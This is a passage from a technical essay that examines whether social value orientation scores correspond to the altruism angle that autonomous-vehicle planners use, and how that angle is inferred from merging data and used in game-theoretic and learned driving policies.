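Evidence from outside such games therefore matters more, but it is more limited. Pletzer and colleagues cite studies in which prosocial people gave more to good causes, volunteered more, helped more at work and did more for the environment. Some of these findings are less impressive than they sound. For example, the volunteering study, by Van Lange, Schippers and Balliet, concerned students signing up for psychology experiments. Frei and colleagues also note that an analysis of their first two waves found only weak correlations between slider scores and people's reports of their own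 helping, such as giving food or money to a homeless person. Unstable reports do not seem to explain the weak correlations, because the reports were at least as stable over the years as the slider scores. The apple task, which involves no division of money, falls somewhere in between. People's type accounted for about 5% of the variation in their choices, a correlation of about 0.22.

### What a correlation of 0.24 is worth

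If half of all players cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a blind guess about a stranger's choice will be right 50% of the time. Suppose the correlation between slider scores and cooperation is 0.24, and scores follow a bell curve, which they do only roughly. Predicting that people with above-average scores will cooperate and those with below-average scores will defect will then be right about 60% of the time. Cooperators score about half a standard deviation higher on average, but the two groups overlap so much that a randomly chosen cooperator outscores a randomly chosen defector only 64% of the time.

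The gain shrinks further when one choice is more common. If 70% of players cooperate, always guessing "cooperate" is right 70% of the time without using any scores. Using the scores as well as possible raises this to just under 71%, because hardly anyone scores low enough to make defection the better guess.

The score predicts differences between groups more reliably than it predicts one person's choice. If half of all players cooperate, about 60% of those above the average score would cooperate, compared with about 40% of those below it. If a researcher drew 100 people from each side of the average, the higher-scoring group would cooperate more in over 99 of 100 such experiments. The correlation is still 0.24, but averaging largely cancels out the many other influences on each person's choice.

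Averaging over one person's choices also helps, though less. A single move in a Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor guide even to the same person's later moves. Frei and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.33 between them over two years. If ten choices by one person correlated with each other at 0.33, and each correlated with the slider score at 0.24, the score's correlation with the average of all ten would be about 0.38. The score is better at predicting how often someone will cooperate than whether they will do so next time, but it still leaves most of the difference between people unexplained.

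The scores are therefore good enough to compare groups, for example to test whether economics students are less prosocial than psychology students or whether some experience makes people more generous on average, but not to predict what a particular person will do next. Knowing a driver's slider score would add, at best, about ten correct guesses per hundred about that driver's choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma. These studies give no such figure for merging, where the driver's speed, hurry and attention also matter.

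## How to put the angle into a vehicle's planner

Schwarting and colleagues' planner uses φ as a weight in an optimization problem, with one φ for each vehicle, and solves the problem again as the traffic changes. They do not give drivers a questionnaire. Later systems often use a different method to find the vehicle's actions, but many keep the same weighted sum of the vehicle's own reward and other people's.

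### The reward and the weight

The planner describes each vehicle by its state (such as position, heading and speed) and its controls (such as acceleration and steering). A reward function scores both at every moment. In their patent, Schwarting and colleagues say this function can include progress along the road, comfort, desired speed, tailgating, collision avoidance, position in the lane and leaving the road. Each term has its own weight, and the weights determine how much progress makes up for a given amount of discomfort.

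Schwarting and colleagues learned the reward function's weights from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101, using inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from observed behaviour. The method assumes that drivers usually, but not always, choose good plans. The probability of a plan is proportional to e^G, where G is the plan's total utility, so a plan that scores one unit higher than another should occur about 2.7 times as often. The method then selects the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

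One version in the patent uses the same function for all other road users, so drivers differ only in their angle. This takes less data than learning a function for each driver, but it treats every other difference between drivers as a difference in φ. A driver who refuses to open a gap because they are late for work looks just like one who doesn't care about other people. The learned weights may also include some courtesy, since people on Highway 101 were presumably not all driving selfishly. If the method treats part of their consideration as a personal dislike of short gaps, a vehicle at 0° will still drive somewhat considerately.

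The planner then applies the utility formula to these rewards. For two vehicles, the utility of the first at any moment is

g₁ = cos(φ₁) · r₁ + sin(φ₁) · r₂

where r₁ is its own reward and r₂ is the other vehicle's. The planner adds up g₁ over all the time steps in its horizon, the few seconds it looks ahead, and includes a final term for the state at the end. The total is the G of the previous formula. The sum matters because a driver who gives way usually loses time first, and the other driver gains it a little later. If the horizon ends too soon, it includes the loss but not the gain, and even a very altruistic driver will seem to have no reason to yield.

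Suppose driver A wants to merge in front of driver B. Yielding would delay B by 2 seconds and save A 6 seconds. If the reward is the time saved, yielding changes B's utility by −2 · cos(φ) + 6 · sin(φ). This is positive when tan(φ) is greater than 1/3, so B yields at any angle above 18.4°.

### Plans that fit together

Each driver's best plan depends on the other's. A Stackelberg game handles this by having a leader choose a plan first and a follower make the best response to it. Schwarting and colleagues say that this can describe a four-way stop, where cars cross in order of arrival, but that in many other situations it is unclear who should lead. They therefore let all the vehicles choose at once and look for a Nash equilibrium.

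The obvious method for finding one is iterated best response. The planner holds A's plan fixed and improves B's, then holds B's fixed and improves A's, and continues until neither plan changes. This may take too many rounds for a moving car, so Schwarting and colleagues restate the problem as a single optimization.

They do this with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard set of equations and inequalities that describe a constrained optimum. Roughly, they require that no small change to a driver's own acceleration or steering would raise that driver's utility without breaking a constraint. The planner passes the conditions for every vehicle to a numerical solver together. The restatement is only locally equivalent to the original problem, because the conditions compare a plan only with small variations on it. Merging ahead of B and merging behind B may both satisfy them, and which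 one the solver finds can depend on its starting point.

A deeper difficulty in the merging example is that either car going first is a Nash equilibrium, whatever B's angle is. Suppose again that time is the only reward. If A plans to wait, it will not use the gap, so B cannot help A by slowing down and holds position at any angle below 90°. If A plans to go, B has to yield at any angle to avoid a collision. The 18.4° threshold applies only if B decides first and expects A to use the gap.

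Buckman, Schwarting and colleagues prove a general version of this for two vehicles in *Semi-Cooperative Control for Autonomous Emergency Vehicles*. If neither vehicle's reward depends directly on what the other does, the other vehicle's reward has no effect on the plan that iterated best response chooses, whatever the angle. A's plan is held fixed while the planner chooses B's, so A's reward is a constant and cannot affect the choice. The angle still has some influence in the 2019 planner if the reward includes terms, such as tailgating, that depend on both cars' positions. The amount of influence then depends on those terms, not only on how much time A would save.

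To fix this, Buckman and colleagues let each driver plan as if also controlling a few vehicles behind, including an ambulance trying to pass. B can then compare "I yield and A goes" with "I hold and A waits", which restores the 18.4° threshold. After two rounds of this, the planner returns to ordinary best responses, and each vehicle carries out only its own part of the plan. In simulations, the ambulance got further when drivers could plan as if they controlled more vehicles.

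### The control loop

The whole of the 2019 method fits into five lines, which the vehicle repeats as it drives:

1. Observe the states of all vehicles.
2. Update the estimates of the other drivers' angles.
3. Choose the vehicle's own angle.
4. Solve for the equilibrium, which gives a plan for every vehicle.
5. Carry out the vehicle's own plan.

The fourth line produces the prediction and the plan together, so the planner can account for B slowing down in response to the car's merge. Many older planners first predict what other drivers will do and then choose a path based on that prediction, ignoring how the car's own actions could change what those drivers do. On recorded highway merges, estimating the drivers' angles made the predictions more accurate than treating everyone as selfish.

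Repeating the loop also limits how long the vehicle acts on a wrong prediction. In the ambulance simulations, each plan covered 5 seconds in 0.2-second steps, and the vehicles carried out the first 2 seconds before planning again.

### What the collision constraint guarantees

Schwarting and colleagues rule out collisions instead of discouraging them with a large penalty. The solver may consider only plans that satisfy the safety constraints, so it cannot accept a crash to save time, whatever the vehicle's own angle. A vehicle at −45° might speed up to close a gap, but it may not plan to hit the car that is trying to enter.

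The constraint is especially important at high angles. At 90°, which is pure altruism, the vehicle's own reward has zero weight, so the terms for its comfort and for keeping its distance have no effect. If crash avoidance were only part of that reward, the planner would give no direct weight to the safety of the vehicle's passengers.

The limit itself is fixed, but the angle can still change how closely the vehicle approaches it. The patent also lists collision avoidance as a possible part of the reward, and Buckman and colleagues add a penalty that rises as vehicles get closer to the forbidden zone. This penalty creates a safety margin that the planner can trade against other goals.

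The guarantee also covers only the plan, which includes a prediction of what other people will do. Suppose the car estimates B's angle at 30° and predicts that B will yield, but B's angle is really 10° and B holds position. The planned merge was collision-free only if B slowed down. Buckman and colleagues acknowledge that, without communication between the vehicles, their method does not guarantee safety if people act irrationally or the estimate of their angle is wrong. Safety can therefore depend on the angles the car infers for other people, though not on the angle a designer assigns to the car. A car that needs B to yield should be able to abandon the merge until B has slowed down.

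### The two rewards need a common scale

The 18.4° threshold is based on counting a second of A's time as much as a second of B's. If the reward function counts A's time at half value, A's 6 seconds count as 3, and B yields only when tan(φ) is greater than 2/3, which means φ is above 33.7°. In the same situation, a driver at 25° therefore yields under the first reward function but holds position under the second.

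For the same reason, the angle inferred from a driver's behaviour depends on the function, so a driver at 30° under the first function is at about 49° under the second. The angle therefore has a fixed meaning, such as 45° for equal concern, only if the two rewards share a scale.

In the questionnaires, the experimenter makes the two payoffs comparable by paying both people in the same money or points, though $10 may still matter more to one of them. A planner that uses one reward function for every driver assumes that their rewards are comparable. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models traffic at bottlenecks and weighs a vehicle's own delay against the extra delay that the vehicle causes in the whole system. Both are delays, so 45° means that a minute of one counts as much as a minute of the other. However, the model leaves out comfort and perceived danger.

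Other systems build the two sides from different quantities. In Poots's reward function, the merging car's own side depends on its speed, while its neighbours' side also depends on the size of the gap it picks and its distance from the middle of that gap. Five weights convert these quantities into points. Doubling the three weights on the neighbours' side would make the car more considerate without changing φ, so 45° represents equal concern only if those weights are right.

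With more than two vehicles, the designer must also decide how to combine the other vehicles' rewards. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) adds them up, while *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) averages them. Suppose B has five vehicles nearby and yielding helps only A. The threshold stays at 18.4° with the sum but rises to 59° with the average, because A's 6-second saving then counts as only 1.2 seconds. If yielding saved all five vehicles 6 seconds each, the threshold would be 18.4° with the average and 3.8° with the sum. An angle from one system therefore means little in the other unless you also know the number of vehicles.

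Buckman and colleagues also use an average, but they give each driver a separate angle towards every other vehicle. A driver can then have an angle of 45° towards an ambulance and 0° towards everyone else. This is more realistic, since few people treat an ambulance like any other car, but the planner has many more angles to estimate.

Comparing drivers' angles also requires a common scale. In a prompt for an intersection game from *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), the two sides' angles should add up to about 90°, with one side assertive and the other accommodating. Two drivers at 30° total 60°, which looks somewhat too aggressive. If each driver's function counted the other's reward at half value, the same behaviour would give both an angle of 49°, and the total of 98° would look about right.

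*SocialDriveGen* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the 2019 formula, which puts weight on all of r₂, including the other driver's progress towards a goal. Drivers usually can't see where someone else is going or how urgent the trip is, so *SocialDriveGen* limits their concern for others to what they can infer, such as safety and comfort. It is right to exclude destinations, but excluding all progress would go too far, because B can see that A is stuck at the end of a ramp without knowing where A is going.

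### Why a slider score is not the planner's φ

People with different values of φ can get the same Slider Measure score, and the difference in φ can change what a planner should predict, so the score can't reliably be used as φ.

Murphy and colleagues do not give a conversion between the two angles, but it follows from the end points of their six items. On each line, a person who maximizes the utility formula switches from one end to the other when φ passes a threshold. In item 4, for example, moving from 85/15 to 50/100 costs the person 35 and gives the other 85. The person makes that move when tan(φ) is greater than 35/85, which means above 22.4°. Doing the same for the other items and applying the scoring rule gives these results for angles from 0° to 90°:

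| Planner's φ | Slider score | Answer that changes at the start of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 22.4° | 7.82° | item 1, to 85/85 |
| 22.4° to 23.2° | 28.6° | item 4, to 50/100 |
| 23.2° to 45° | 37.09° | item 6, to 85/85 |
| 45° to 66.8° | 52.91° | item 5, to 50/100 |
| 66.8° to 90° | 61.39° | item 3, to 50/100 |

In the merging example, people in the first row, who score 7.82°, can have a φ on either side of the 18.4° threshold. A planner that used the score as φ would predict that they all hold position, but someone whose real φ is 20° also scores 7.82° and would yield. If A's time counts at half value, the threshold is 33.7°, and people who score 37.09° could have a φ on either side of it.

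At the top of the scale, the score understates people's generosity. A perfect altruist, who scores 61.39°, would give up any amount of time to save another driver a moment. But a planner that used that score as φ would predict that the altruist would refuse to lose 1 second to save someone else half a second.

People who score between the values in the table are mostly not following the linear formula. Someone who always picks the most equal split scores 37.48°, according to Murphy and colleagues. Someone who wants the largest total scores almost the same, 37.09°, but the two could behave differently whenever the option with the largest total is unequal. A researcher who wants a φ for a planner would do better to ask people about trade-offs in the planner's units, such as how many seconds they would lose to save another driver ten.

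### Solving on the road or training in advance

The main practical objection to the game is that it has to be solved while the car is moving. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) review the field in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* and conclude that game-theoretic models are still hard to run in real time, and that most handle only two vehicles or treat larger groups as a set of pairs. In the highway merge that Schwarting and colleagues use as an illustration, two cars play the game and the other 50 are treated as obstacles. Buckman and colleagues simulated up to 100 drivers, but capped the best responses at three rounds in the larger simulations and say that speed was not their main concern.

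*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, still lists the search for equilibria and the assumption that drivers are rational as limits of the approach. A planner can simplify the search by giving each vehicle a short list of manoeuvres and checking every combination. But with five manoeuvres per vehicle, the number of combinations rises from 625 for four vehicles to 390,625 for eight.

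An equilibrium may also not exist, as *Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory* (2025) acknowledges about its own method. A strongly competitive driver could cause this. If B wants to block whichever of two gaps A enters, and A wants whichever gap B leaves open, one of them always has a reason to change plans.

The main alternative is to do the hard calculation in advance, using reinforcement learning. A designer puts the same weighted sum into the reward, and a policy, the rule that turns what the car senses into an action, improves by trial and error in a simulator. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) does this for a car that meets a pedestrian, citing the long calculations needed to find a Nash equilibrium. Training may be slow, but afterwards the car only has to evaluate the policy.

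The angle is harder to change in a trained policy than in the game-theoretic planner, which can use a new φ on its next pass through the loop. A policy trained at 45° has that weight built into its behaviour, so the designer has to train another policy for each angle or make φ an input from the start.

The learned policy also lacks the hard constraint unless the designer adds it separately. In Poots's reward function, a crash replaces the weighted sum with a fixed penalty, so training makes crashes rare but does not rule them out. If the penalty were 100 points and a bold merge gained 1 point, a policy that maximized its expected reward would accept any extra crash risk below about 1%. The angle φ changes how many points the merge gains but not the size of the penalty, so safety can depend on the assigned angle. Wang and colleagues add that policies trained by treating other drivers as part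 of the environment are often unstable and lack performance guarantees even when training converges.

In exchange, the learned policy needs less information about the people around it. The game-theoretic planner needs recordings of human driving to learn the rewards, a model of how each vehicle moves, and an estimate of every driver's angle. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning* trains altruistic vehicles without knowing the human drivers' angles. But the simulator still has to contain drivers who react to the car, and the learned policy depends on how they behave. If they always brake for a merging car, the policy will learn to push in, and it may continue to do so among real drivers who don't brake. Assumptions about people that are built into a simulator are also harder to inspect than a list of estimated angles.

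Some newer designs combine the two approaches. *Driving is a Game* (2025) adds learned predictions to a planner based on iterated best response. In others, a trained policy estimates how cooperative the surrounding drivers are and guides an optimizer, which chooses the vehicle's movements. The optimizer keeps collision avoidance as a hard constraint, but the constraint applies to predicted movements, so it is only as reliable as the predictions.

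## How to infer a driver's angle from motion, and what the estimate means

A planner that uses other drivers' angles has to infer them from how people drive, the only evidence available on the road. Schwarting and colleagues do this by reversing the planner's model, which normally predicts a driver's path from an angle. They take the path a driver has just followed and look for the angle that would have led the model to predict it.

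### From a path to an angle

The program starts with several candidate angles. For each one, it solves the driving game to find the path a driver with that angle should take, then measures how far this path is from the one the driver actually took. It then shifts probability toward the candidates with smaller errors. A moment later, it repeats the process with new observations.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Car A wants to merge ahead of car B. Each metre that B drops back is worth 1 unit to A, while dropping back d metres costs B d²/20 units, so the first few metres are cheap and later ones are expensive. B's utility is

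U = −cos(φ) · d²/20 + sin(φ) · d

which is highest at d = 10 · tan(φ). A driver at 0° should therefore stay put, and one at 45° should drop back 10 metres. Suppose B drops back 5.

Schwarting and colleagues describe two ways to turn the error into a probability. One is a Gaussian kernel, which gives each candidate a weight of exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance between the predicted and actual paths and σ is a tolerance that the engineer chooses. The other is a maximum-entropy likelihood, which depends on how close the actual path comes to being the best one for a driver with the candidate angle. As in the method for learning rewards, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility. If all four candidates below start out equally likely and the kernel's tolerance is 2 metres, the results are:

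| Candidate angle | Predicted drop | Probability with the kernel | Probability with maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 m | 3% | 12% |
| 15° | 2.7 m | 33% | 33% |
| 30° | 5.8 m | 61% | 39% |
| 45° | 10 m | 3% | 15% |

Both methods favour 30°, but the kernel gives it much more probability because its 2-metre tolerance is stricter than these rewards imply. In the maximum-entropy version, the size of the rewards sets the tolerance. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave each driver's best path unchanged but would make the same 5 metres count as far stronger evidence. An engineer who gets the size of the rewards wrong can therefore estimate the angle roughly correctly but be much too confident or too uncertain about it.

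For each new observation, the program multiplies the probabilities by new weights and rescales them to add up to one, which is Bayes' rule. If a second observation fits the candidate angles exactly as the first did, the kernel's probability for 30° rises from 61% to 77%. But this multiplication assumes that the driver's angle stays the same. To track an angle that changes, an estimator has to give older observations less weight, or a long period of holding position will outweigh the moment when the driver gives way.

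### Why most driving reveals nothing about the angle

Suppose A isn't trying to merge, so it gains nothing when B drops back. The second term of B's utility disappears, and B's best plan at any angle below 90° is to hold its position. All four candidates predict the same path, so the kernel gives them equal weights and the probabilities don't change. The estimated angle for a car that isn't interacting with anyone therefore mostly reflects the engineer's starting assumption.

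Schwarting and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle is 80°. At first the two cars hardly affect each other, and the estimate is inaccurate and very uncertain. It converges quickly on the true value as the autonomous car nears the end of its lane, then drifts away again after the merge. The simulation shows that the method can recover a driver's angle if the driver has one, but not whether human drivers do, because the researchers chose the simulated driver's angle.

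The car therefore gets the useful evidence in the same few seconds in which it has to decide whether to go. In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) consider it "almost impossible" to infer a driver's social preferences in real time during a short encounter. They instead train cooperative vehicles against many kinds of simulated driver, so the vehicles don't need an estimate.

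The two drivers' interests also have to conflict. If moving over suits B and helps A too, anyone between 0° and 90° will do it, so the manoeuvre does not narrow the range of possible angles. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) estimates a payoff table for each recorded lane change between human-driven and automated vehicles, then tests whether the event was a social dilemma, separately for the vehicle that changes lanes and the vehicle that must respond. An estimator could use such a test to discard encounters in which a selfish driver and a considerate one would do the same thing.

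### The 92 merges

Schwarting and colleagues tested their estimator on 92 on-ramp merges into congested traffic from NGSIM, a public dataset of vehicle positions that includes data from US Highway 101. They compared four ways of predicting where the cars would go.

| Prediction method | Squared position error, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline: each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
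| Game in which everyone is selfish (0°) | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle that changes during the merge | 0.753 |

The widely quoted 25% improvement compares the last row with the first. About 5 points of it come from modelling the interaction while assuming everyone is selfish. Adding the angle then cuts the error from 0.947 to 0.753, or about 20%. These are squared errors, so the corresponding drop in root-mean-square error, which is measured in metres, is only about 11%.

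Schwarting and colleagues chose the fixed angle in hindsight, separately for each merge, as the single angle that fitted best over the whole interaction. On the road, that angle could be found only once the merge was over, and a car that had to commit to one early would probably predict worse than 0.821 suggests. The changing angle did better still, which is impressive given this advantage, but awkward for the view that the angle is a trait. If each driver had one stable weight and the rest of the model were right, a fixed angle chosen in hindsight should have been very hard to beat.

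Errors in the recordings complicate second-by-second estimates. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, point out that cameras above a road record only positions, from which researchers must reconstruct speeds and accelerations. NGSIM gives a position every tenth of a second, so if one position is wrong by 10 centimetres, the calculated speed is off by 1 metre per second and the acceleration can be off by 20 metres per second squared, about twice what emergency braking produces. Smoothing removes such spikes but blurs the moment when a driver lifts off the accelerator to make room. These errors affect all four methods in the table, so they probably do not explain the ranking. They matter more when interpreting a single driver's angle at a single moment.

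The test also lacks a simple baseline that gives every driver the same moderate angle. Without one, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from estimating each driver's angle and how much comes from no longer assuming that everyone is selfish.

### Newer estimators

*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) made that comparison. Its system estimates a driver's angle from three seconds of the vehicle's motion, using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It passes the estimate to a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a predicted path step by step. The network also receives the planned path of the car making the prediction. Zhou, Peng and Ma tested the system on NGSIM and on highD, a set of drone recordings of 110,000 vehicles on German highways, and also ran it with the same angle for every driver. The table gives the average position error over the next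 five seconds.

| Angle given to the network | Error on NGSIM | Error on highD |
|---|---|---|
| 0° for everyone | 0.33 m | 0.30 m |
| 45° for everyone | 0.31 m | 0.28 m |
| 90° for everyone | 0.36 m | 0.32 m |
| Estimated for each driver | 0.28 m | 0.24 m |

Individual estimates therefore cut the error by 10–14% compared with using the best single angle for everyone, and by 15–20% compared with assuming that everyone is selfish. This is good evidence that the estimates are informative, though the gain is 3 or 4 centimetres. The errors look small partly because this score counts only the closest of several predicted paths. The root-mean-square error five seconds ahead on NGSIM is 2.85 metres, compared with 3.33 for the best rival system. Removing the car's own planned path raised the error on NGSIM to 0.32 or 0.33 metres, so knowing that path helped at least as much as knowing the other driver's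 angle.

The estimated angles are harder to accept than the predictions. In one NGSIM example from Zhou and colleagues, a car travelling at about 16 metres per second tries to merge into a lane where another car is travelling at about 7. The slower car stays slow while the faster one brakes to fit in behind or ahead of it, and the slower driver's estimated angle rises from about 0° to about 135°. Zhou and colleagues call this strongly altruistic, but pure altruism is 90°. At 135° the utility formula gives the driver's own reward a negative weight, so the driver would want to be worse off. A simpler explanation is that the driver was slow because the lane was slow. The problem may come partly from the starting range of angles, which the paper limits to 0–90° in one place but extends to the full circle in another.

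Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, use a much simpler estimate. They want to know whether a driver in the next lane will let a car in or pass it first, and they calculate that driver's angle as

φ = arctan(distance the other car has just moved / distance the driver's own car has just moved)

Two cars at the same speed give an angle of 45°. If the driver is going 5 metres per second and the other car 10, the angle is 63°, whatever the reason for the difference. A driver stuck behind a lorry therefore looks generous, and one whose car has broken down looks perfectly altruistic when another car passes.

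Wang, Jin and colleagues then feed the angle into a Bayesian network, a model of how several variables depend on each other, together with the relative distance, speed and acceleration. After filtering the Highway 101 recordings, they had 36 usable conflicts, 16 in which the driver yielded and 20 in which the driver passed. The 2,196 training samples consist of 61 frames from each conflict, so far fewer than 2,196 are independent observations. The drivers who yielded had higher angles, but part of that relationship was guaranteed because the researchers had used the angle as one of two criteria for classifying drivers as yielding.

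The Slider Measure's score is based on a ratio of the amounts allocated to the other person and to oneself. Everyone who takes the questionnaire chooses from the same six lines, so different amounts reflect different choices. Drivers on the road face different options, so a ratio of distances mixes what a driver wanted with what the traffic allowed. Only a model of the alternatives can separate the two. The 2019 method has such a model, which is an advantage if the model is right.

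### Seconds and months

In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues use as their main example, the estimate for the driver already on the highway is selfish at first, and the driver leaves no gap. Three seconds later the driver drops back and the estimate becomes prosocial. After the other car merges, the driver closes up and the estimate becomes selfish again. People's slider scores change by an average of about 6° from one month to the next. If the inferred angle and the slider score measured the same thing, this driver would have changed more in three seconds than most people do in a month.

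The driver's weights probably stayed the same while the situation changed. Until it was clear that the other car was going to merge, dropping back would have helped nobody, so a driver at 45° had no more reason to do it than one at 0°. Once the intention was clear, the considerate driver dropped back. An estimator that assumes both drivers already know each other's plans can fit the delay only with a low angle. Van Lange and colleagues suggested that orientation varies with the partner, but that would explain changes between encounters, and here the partner is the same throughout.

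Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged among (P < 0.002). Personality is an unlikely explanation, because many of the drivers in the highway lane had presumably merged from a ramp themselves a few minutes earlier. A merging driver is running out of road and has more to gain from going immediately. If the reward function undervalues that gain, the model compensates by estimating a lower angle.

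For example, suppose that in the reward function, pushing in lowers the merging driver's reward by 1 unit, for discomfort, and the reward of the driver behind by 3. Only someone with an angle below about −18° would push in, so anyone who does looks competitive. But suppose the function omits the 5 units of relief the merging driver gets from not having to stop at the end of the ramp. Pushing in then gives the merging driver a net gain of 4 units, and anyone with an angle below about 53° would do it, including someone who weighs both people equally.

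### Other reasons to give way

A driver who slows down beside a merging car may be courteous, but may also be cautious, believe the other car has priority, expect it to force its way in, or be looking at a phone. A driver who holds position may be late or may not have noticed anyone waiting. Expectations are an especially serious problem because, in the laboratory games that Pletzer and colleagues reviewed, they were about twice as strongly correlated with cooperation as orientation was. A purely selfish driver who expects a car to force its way in will brake to avoid a collision, which looks the same from above as braking out of kindness.

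Valiente and colleagues deal with part of this by separating egoism from aggressiveness. They treat egoism as a social preference, defined by how much a driver cares about others, and aggressiveness as an individual trait, defined by what the driver's actions cause. The two are correlated, but an aggressive driver isn't necessarily selfish. Someone may brake late and leave short gaps out of habit but still gladly let people in. *SocialDriveGen* similarly argues that a single angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver, who cares a lot about their own safety and little about other people's, from a reckless one, who cares little about either. The angle records only the ratio of the two weights, so a driver with weights of 1 and 0.25 and another with weights of 0.2 and 0.05 are both at 14°, though the second may be much more willing to risk a crash to save time.

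Individual drivers may have little influence on how a merge turns out, judging by an experiment by Siebinga and colleagues at Delft University of Technology. Each of nine pairs of people merged 110 times in a simulator that showed both cars from above. Neither driver had right of way, and the cars always started on a collision course, with 11 combinations of relative position and speed. When neither car had an advantage, the two went first about equally often. In five of the ten other conditions, the car on one particular side went first in every trial that did not end in a collision, whoever was driving, and in a sixth there was one exception. Differences between drivers could affect who went first only in the remaining conditions, where the starting positions and speeds did not fully determine the outcome.

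This undermines judging drivers by who gave way. In *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) sorted recorded merges into "courteous" ones, where the driver behind made room, and "rude" ones, where that driver competed for the space. Siebinga and colleagues object that such labels may reflect the cars' positions and speeds. In their own experiment, the same person would have been labeled courteous in one trial and rude in the next.

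The Delft experiment may understate how much drivers differ on a real ramp, however. Siebinga and colleagues told participants to keep to their starting speed, and the steering wheel vibrated when they didn't. Participants had no reason to hurry, so selfish drivers had little to gain. Each participant also faced the same partner throughout and may have settled into a routine. These limitations still don't justify labels that ignore the starting positions.

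Siebinga and colleagues also found that drivers chose a level of acceleration or braking, held it, and changed it only when something prompted a new decision. The model behind the estimates assumes that drivers are always maximizing utility, which would make them adjust their speed continuously. The researchers conclude that drivers look for a plan that is good enough and stick to it until it stops working. This could produce some of the swings in the inferred angle, because a driver who already intends to make room looks selfish until the next decision, and then suddenly looks generous.

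The assumption of equilibrium is also doubtful, at least between drivers and pedestrians. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (Kalantari et al., 2023) found that their behaviour at crossings without signals did not match the Nash equilibrium. If people don't play the equilibrium, an estimator based on it will adjust the angle to compensate.

### Do slider scores show up on the road?

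The most direct test of whether an inferred angle measures orientation would be to give drivers the slider, infer their angles from their driving, and compare the two. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is a University of Leeds experiment that compared slider scores with who went first but did not infer any angles. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted in *Who goes first?* that the vehicle work all relies on the assumption that road users' orientation affects how an encounter ends, and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested it.

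One study paired 32 drivers in a motion-based simulator with 32 pedestrians who walked around a room with the street scene projected on its walls. Each pair met 40 times, half of them at zebra crossings, where British pedestrians have priority. The car was between 3 and 7 seconds away when a tone prompted the pedestrian to step up to the kerb. All participants were asked to imagine being late for an important meeting, and they completed the SVO slider measure afterwards.

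The difference between the two people's slider scores did not predict who went first (p = 0.74), but the time gap and the type of crossing predicted it strongly. The sample is small, so there could still be an effect, but the confidence interval limits its size. At either end of the interval, a 20° difference in scores would have had less effect than an extra 0.6 seconds of time gap. A zebra crossing had about the same effect as an extra 2.7 seconds. A driver who stops at a zebra crossing is probably following a rule, and an estimator that left out the rule would assign that driver a high angle.

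Kalantari, Yang and colleagues did find two hints of an effect. At crossings without a zebra, pedestrians tended to go first more often when the driver was more altruistic than they were, but the researchers saw this pattern in a graph and did not test it for significance. Pedestrians who were more altruistic than their driver also hesitated longer before crossing, by about 0.02 seconds for each degree of difference (p = 0.04). Because the study tested several outcomes, one result at that level is weak evidence.

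The experiment was unlikely to detect a modest effect. The average slider scores were around 53° for both groups, unusually close to the maximum of 61.39°, which left little room for generous people to score much higher than others. Telling everyone they were late may have reduced the differences further. And because the analysis used only the difference between the two scores, it could not show whether the driver's own score mattered.

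A survey of speeding gives a less direct test with many more people. In *Social values behind the wheel*, Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026) gave the slider to 361 drivers in the West Midlands, 468 in Athens and 118 in Valencia. They also showed the drivers pictures of urban roads and asked how likely they would be to exceed the speed limit. Average scores were almost the same in the three places (28.0°, 29.5° and 29.8°), but the relation between orientation and speeding differed between them.

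In the West Midlands, a history of risky driving was less closely linked to stated speeding among more prosocial drivers. These drivers also responded more to traffic and road design, and both results are roughly what one would expect if they cared more about other road users. In Athens, the link between usual speeding habits and how likely drivers said they were to speed was stronger among prosocial drivers. The evidence from Valencia was less consistent. A weight on other people's safety should affect driving in the same direction everywhere, so either local norms matter a great deal or some of these effects are noise.

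Some scores from the West Midlands, where the pattern was clearest, are also suspect. The scores there range from −28.21° to 68.49°, but complete answers to the six standard items can only give scores from −16.26° to 61.39°. Some must therefore come from incomplete answers or a different calculation. The Athens and Valencia scores are within the limits.

Another result from the West Midlands survey supports treating courtesy and risk-taking separately. Drivers who reported more often adjusting their speed to help someone overtake, or letting pedestrians cross when they didn't have to, also reported a higher likelihood of speeding. An observer who saw such a driver wave a pedestrian across would infer a high angle, but might infer a low one after seeing the same driver speeding on an empty street. The survey did not check these reports against how people actually drove.

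Kalantari (2023) published the measurements from the Leeds experiment in *Data for Who goes first?*, so researchers could attempt the missing comparison by inferring an angle from each driver's 40 encounters and comparing it with the driver's slider score. But if the true correlation were 0.24, as in Murphy and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, a study of 32 drivers would have about a 25% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require about 134 drivers.

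It would make sense first to estimate the angle separately from each half of a driver's encounters and check whether the two estimates agree, much as psychologists test the reliability of a questionnaire. Highway recordings are poorly suited to this because they show each driver only briefly. The highD cameras, for example, cover 420 metres of road, which a car at 100 km/h crosses in 15 seconds.

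### Useful without being a trait

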